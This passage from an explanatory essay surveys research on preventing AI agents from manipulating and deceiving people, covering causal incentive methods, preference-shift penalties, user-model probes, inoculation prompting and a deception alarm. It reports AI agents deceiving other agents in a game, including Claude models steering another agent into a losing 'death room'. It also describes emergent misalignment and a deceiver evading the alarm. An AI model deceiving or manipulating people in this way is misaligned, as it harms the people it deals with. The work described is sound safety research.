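Another approach removes the agent's reason to influence someone's mind. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few of us would trust a company to specify which beliefs its recommender should encourage.

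The method uses a causal diagram to find paths that run from the agent's action, through the delicate part, to the agent's reward. Any such path gives the agent an incentive to use the delicate part as a means to reward. The method cuts the path by calculating the reward with the delicate part as it would have developed after a harmless default action.

A companion app might reward its chatbot for the number of days Ruth returns next week. Helping her plan a meal adds 0.3 of a day, because she wants another recipe. Hinting that her friends are tired of her grief adds a whole day, because it makes her lonelier. If her loneliness is treated as the delicate part, the reward is calculated as if she were only as lonely as a neutral reply would have left her. The chatbot then still gets 0.3 for helping with the meal, but nothing for the hint.

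Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent fetching an ice cream. The long path is worth 1, because the ice cream has half melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path is worth 10, but someone is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate has no incentive to push them, so it takes the long path. However, if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path and has no incentive to pull them out.

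The researchers also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' tastes, and it didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues stress that the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. It is less plausible that someone recently widowed would be stable in this sense.

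The calculation also needs a good estimate of what would have happened if the agent had taken the default action. When the agent acts over several steps, experiments alone can't provide this estimate, so developers must simulate the person or make further assumptions.

If a developer cuts every path through a person's mind, the agent loses its incentive to teach as well as its incentive to manipulate. In one of Sahbane and colleagues' games, an agent could gain only by telling another player something useful, and under this method it learned nothing. Likewise, a tutor rewarded for Leila's exam score would gain nothing by explaining fractions if her knowledge counted as delicate. Its developer would have to leave the path through her knowledge open and close those through her guilt or her fear of failure. That requires the developer to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, and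 to mark the distinction in a diagram before training begins.

### Penalising changes in what people want

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) penalise an agent for changing users' preferences, even when it had no incentive to do so. They train a model on records of users' choices to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences, then compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", which are changes they are prepared to trust.

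One approach to training a recommender uses two rough standards: the user's initial preferences, and how those preferences would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The system earns reward for items that people would value under either standard, as well as under the preferences it has actually produced.

| How the recommended items score | No penalty | With penalty |
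|---|---|---|
| Under the preferences the system produced | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Under the user's starting preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under preferences formed by random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the system did best on the usual measure, engagement under current preferences, but it led users to things that were worth nothing to them by their original tastes. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The penalised system was trained to increase the total, so the rise in the total mainly shows that the training worked.

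Carroll and colleagues simulated all the users, in an environment built to reward manipulation. They also had to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, which real people may not follow. Their standards are deliberately cautious, so the system can lose reward for changes that people welcome. For example, a reluctant pupil who comes to enjoy maths has moved far from her starting preferences, but few parents would want a tutor to prevent that. The method suits a recommender or a companion app, whose users mostly haven't asked it to change them. For a tutor, the pupil or her parents would have to say which changes they want.

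### Training on written principles

Developers can write principles that depend on context, which is hard to do with a single penalty. For example, a principle can allow bluffing in a game everyone has joined but forbid it in a sale. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and developers use its choices to provide the reward for further training.

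The weakness is that the model has to judge which situation it is in. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement, though not with that aim. Four AI agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone in the room and less to agents who share it. An agent that chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One agent secretly knows which room that is. It can get the full 2 points without misleading anyone, by warning the others and agreeing with them who goes where.

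The informed agent deceived in 73 per cent of 392 runs, although nobody had told the agents to do so. Rates for the eight models ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The researchers count staying silent as deception, which explains most of Grok's figure. The two Claude models went further, proposing the death room to another agent in 82 and 90 per cent of their runs.

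Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to lie within a game that a user has set up, so the Claude models may have treated the experiment as such a game. But the other agents did not know that anyone had secret information, so they had not accepted being misled about it. When the researchers told all the agents that one of them had secret information, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. If the models bluffed only when everyone understood the game, one would expect this announcement to increase deception.

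Casey and colleagues also tried two ways of making an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest. One adds a fixed "honesty" direction to the model's internal activity while it runs, and cut deception to 0 per cent. The other trains the model to answer honestly while disturbing its inputs to make honesty harder, and cut deception to 6 per cent. Other researchers had developed both methods for different tests, so the methods' success here is encouraging. But both are indiscriminate. Casey and colleagues report that both had earlier suppressed lying by impostors in the game Among Us, where the impostor's role is to lie. A developer could turn the honesty direction on for sales and off for games, but something outside the model would have to do the switching.

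### Reading and changing the model's picture of the user

None of these methods shows a developer what an agent has inferred about someone. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found some of these inferences inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education and social class. They then trained probes, simple formulas that take a weighted sum of the numbers inside the chatbot and convert it into a probability. The best probes identified each characteristic correctly in 94 to 98 per cent of the conversations held back from training.

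The researchers could also change the user model by pushing the chatbot's internal activity towards, for example, "lower class" while it wrote a reply. In tests with 30 questions for each characteristic, the answers changed in the expected direction at least 93 per cent of the time. In one disturbing case, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's class to low.

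This lets inspectors check whether an agent is using an inference or merely has it. An inspector could set a shop assistant's estimate of Omar's wealth to high and then to low, without changing the conversation. If the quoted price changed, the assistant would be using the estimate. A developer could also fix the estimate at a neutral value when the assistant quotes a price, but leave it alone when the assistant explains how to look after a piano.

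Chen and colleagues put the probes' readings on a dashboard beside the chat, with controls for correcting them. The 19 people who tried it liked seeing what the chatbot had inferred and felt more in control. Most came from science or technology, and half had doctorates, so other users may find the dashboard less helpful.

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and these were trained on broad demographic traits, not on whether Ruth is too lonely to leave or how much Omar will pay. The imaginary users may also have been easier to classify than real ones, since a model asked to play an older woman may exaggerate. And a model could store the same information in a form the probe misses, so a neutral reading doesn't prove that the model has no estimate of the user's traits.

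### Whether licensed bluffing spreads

A language model that learns to bluff in games might also bluff when it answers emails or sells things. Pluribus doesn't pose this risk, because it can only play poker.

Some effects of training carry over from one game to another. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on games with hidden roles. They became better at voting against the hidden player, even in games they had not trained on. When deceiving, they also came to prefer accusations that the game record could not refute over factual claims that it could. A sales agent with the same habit would be hard to catch lying, but the study did not test models outside games.

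A developer may be able to train an agent to read people without teaching it to influence them. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) rewarded the two skills separately. Models reliably got better at inferring roles and predicting decisions. They could also learn to influence votes, but those gains depended more on how the researchers defined the reward and set up the game.

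Bad behaviour that a model learns in one narrow task can spread to many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, models trained to write insecure code may give malicious answers on other subjects. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained to show narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian traits told more harmful lies in a separate task, an average of 1.44 compared with 1.03 for untrained models. But those traits are antisocial, and bluffing between willing players is not. Training a model to play poker might teach it to lie in other situations, or only to bluff in poker.

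Developers can influence which lesson a model learns by telling it during training that the behaviour is wanted there, a technique called inoculation prompting. Normally, a model rewarded for insecure code may become harmful in general. If every training example includes an instruction to be malicious, the instruction already explains the behaviour, so the model has less reason to change how it acts when the instruction is absent. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way very rarely showed the unwanted trait by default.

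In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with harmless traits. They rewarded a model for answers that were playful and brief, though they wanted only the playfulness. When they asked for brevity during training and left the request out afterwards, the model stayed almost as playful but lost nearly all of its brevity.

For a poker-playing language model, the instruction could be a true statement, placed at the start of every training hand, that all the players have agreed to a game in which bluffing is allowed. Bluffing would then be tied to that agreement, as it should be.

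The unwanted trait remains, however, and similar wording can bring it out. Models inoculated against the effects of insecure code behaved badly again when told "You are evil". They also did so when told that they wrote insecure code, or even secure code. A model that has learned to bluff when prompted with a statement about poker might therefore also bluff when a user repeats Albert Carr's argument that business is a game and everyone knows it.

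The method also depends on the instruction drawing out the trait. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that draw it out more strongly also inoculate better. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), many inoculation prompts fail to draw out the trait at all, perhaps because models refuse harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings before settling on one that asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". Bluffing at cards should be easier to draw out, since few models refuse to do it.

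Stating permission may also encourage more deception than an agent needs. In the bidding tasks of *Evolving Deception* (2026), explicit permission raised one measure of how densely GPT-5 deceived from 0.64 to 0.78, without winning it more bids. Agents also deceived often when their instructions didn't mention deception, so leaving out permission was not enough to keep them honest.

None of these studies trained a model to bluff where bluffing is allowed and then tested whether it misled customers. A developer could run that test fairly cheaply. It could train one copy of a model on poker with the statement that the players consent to bluffing, and another copy on poker without that statement. Both copies would then try to sell pianos to volunteers who know that the seller may try to mislead them.

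### Checking that the permission is real

If an agent's behavior depends on whether permission was given, people who want it to misbehave have a reason to claim that it was. The Zurich researchers made this claim in their prompt, which contained nothing that could have shown it was false.

False claims of consent can be common even if few users are dishonest. Suppose 2 per cent of the people who ask an agent to run persuasion tests want to run them on people who haven't agreed, and all of them claim consent. Among the other 98 per cent, one in ten has consent and says so. Out of every 1,000 requests, 20 then come with a false claim and 98 with a true one, so about 17 per cent of the claims are false. If manipulating someone without consent does 20 times as much harm as a genuine test does good, the agent should go ahead only when it is more than 95 per cent sure that there is consent, but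 the user's claim alone makes it only about 83 per cent sure.

It also matters who consents. If Dev asks a chatbot to nag him until he gets his flu jab, his request is good evidence that he consents, and a mistake would do little harm. Nadia can't consent for Omar in the same way. An agent should give no weight to her assurance that he enjoys a bit of pressure, because the evidence has to come from him.

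The best evidence that someone has agreed is a record made outside the conversation. A poker site could record that a player had joined a table labelled as having bots that study their opponents. The agent could read the record, but neither it nor its principal could alter it. The record would include what the player had agreed to and when the agreement ended, so that the agreement didn't cover a chat after the game. The record still can't show that someone agreed freely, which is the difficulty with Ruth and her companion app.

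An agent might also use its model of a person to check a claim, for example when someone who writes like a child claims to be an adult. Chen and colleagues' best probe for age was right 98 per cent of the time on imaginary users. Even at that accuracy, if 3 per cent of those claiming to be adults were children, about two in five of the people it flagged would be adults. A flag could justify asking for proof of age, but not treating someone as a child. An agent should also use such checks sparingly, because they involve profiling people to find out whether they have agreed to be profiled.

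An agent should accept that someone has withdrawn consent without asking for proof. It will be slightly less useful if it wrongly believes they have withdrawn, but demanding proof would make their original consent worth much less.

Developers could train an agent on sets of nearly identical conversations. In one version, a valid record permits the agent to use what it has inferred about a person's mind. In another, the user merely claims permission, and in a third, the person has withdrawn it. Rewarding the agent for using the inference only in the first version would correct the basic fault of rewarding success alone. The agent might still learn to trust anything that looks like a record, so a separate program should check that the record is genuine.

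### An alarm for the weaker side

All of these methods depend on the agent's developer, who may not want to use them. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the weaker party a way to notice that something is wrong. An agent that reasons about other minds to a certain depth can't correctly model one that reasons a step deeper, so it can't work out how the deeper one is deceiving it. But it may still notice that the other's behaviour doesn't fit anything it expected.

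They test this in a game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of a sum of money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver assumes that senders either make random offers or follow a simple selfish rule. It refuses low offers from a selfish sender to get higher ones, but it accepts anything from a random sender, because refusing wouldn't affect later offers. A more sophisticated sender exploits this by opening with a generous offer, which a selfish sender would hardly ever make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and keeps accepting them as they shrink.

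The alarm compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files, and compares the result with 200 simulated sequences, since a run of similar low offers compresses more than random ones do. It also checks whether the receiver has earned about as much as it should have by then. If the behaviour fits no type of sender that the receiver knows, the receiver refuses every later offer. Refusing hurts both sides, but a sophisticated sender can foresee it and has to make better offers to prevent it. In the simulations, the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

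The alarm often goes off when it shouldn't. At the strictest settings, almost every truly random sender eventually triggered it. Even with looser settings, the receiver earned about 0.4 a round from such senders instead of the expected 0.5. A deceiver that knows the settings can also stay just inside them, taking less than before but still more than its share. No people took part, and a person's behaviour is much harder to predict than a random sender's.

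A similar alarm could still help people who face a company's agent. Omar can't tell from one conversation whether a rival bidder exists, but a consumer group that collected a thousand conversations might notice that the agent mentioned a rival in nine out of ten, far more often than an honest seller would. Shoppers could then threaten to go elsewhere, which is credible if there are several piano shops. Ruth's threat to leave would be weaker, because she would lose her companion.

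Too much suspicion can also do harm. Alon (2026) reports in *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* that excessive theory of mind can give agents a kind of paranoia, where they read too much into others' behaviour. In Casey and colleagues' game, agents that challenged an honest warning about the death room entered the room twice as often as those that didn't. An alarm for shoppers would therefore work better if it pointed to the particular claim that looks false instead of warning them against the seller in general.
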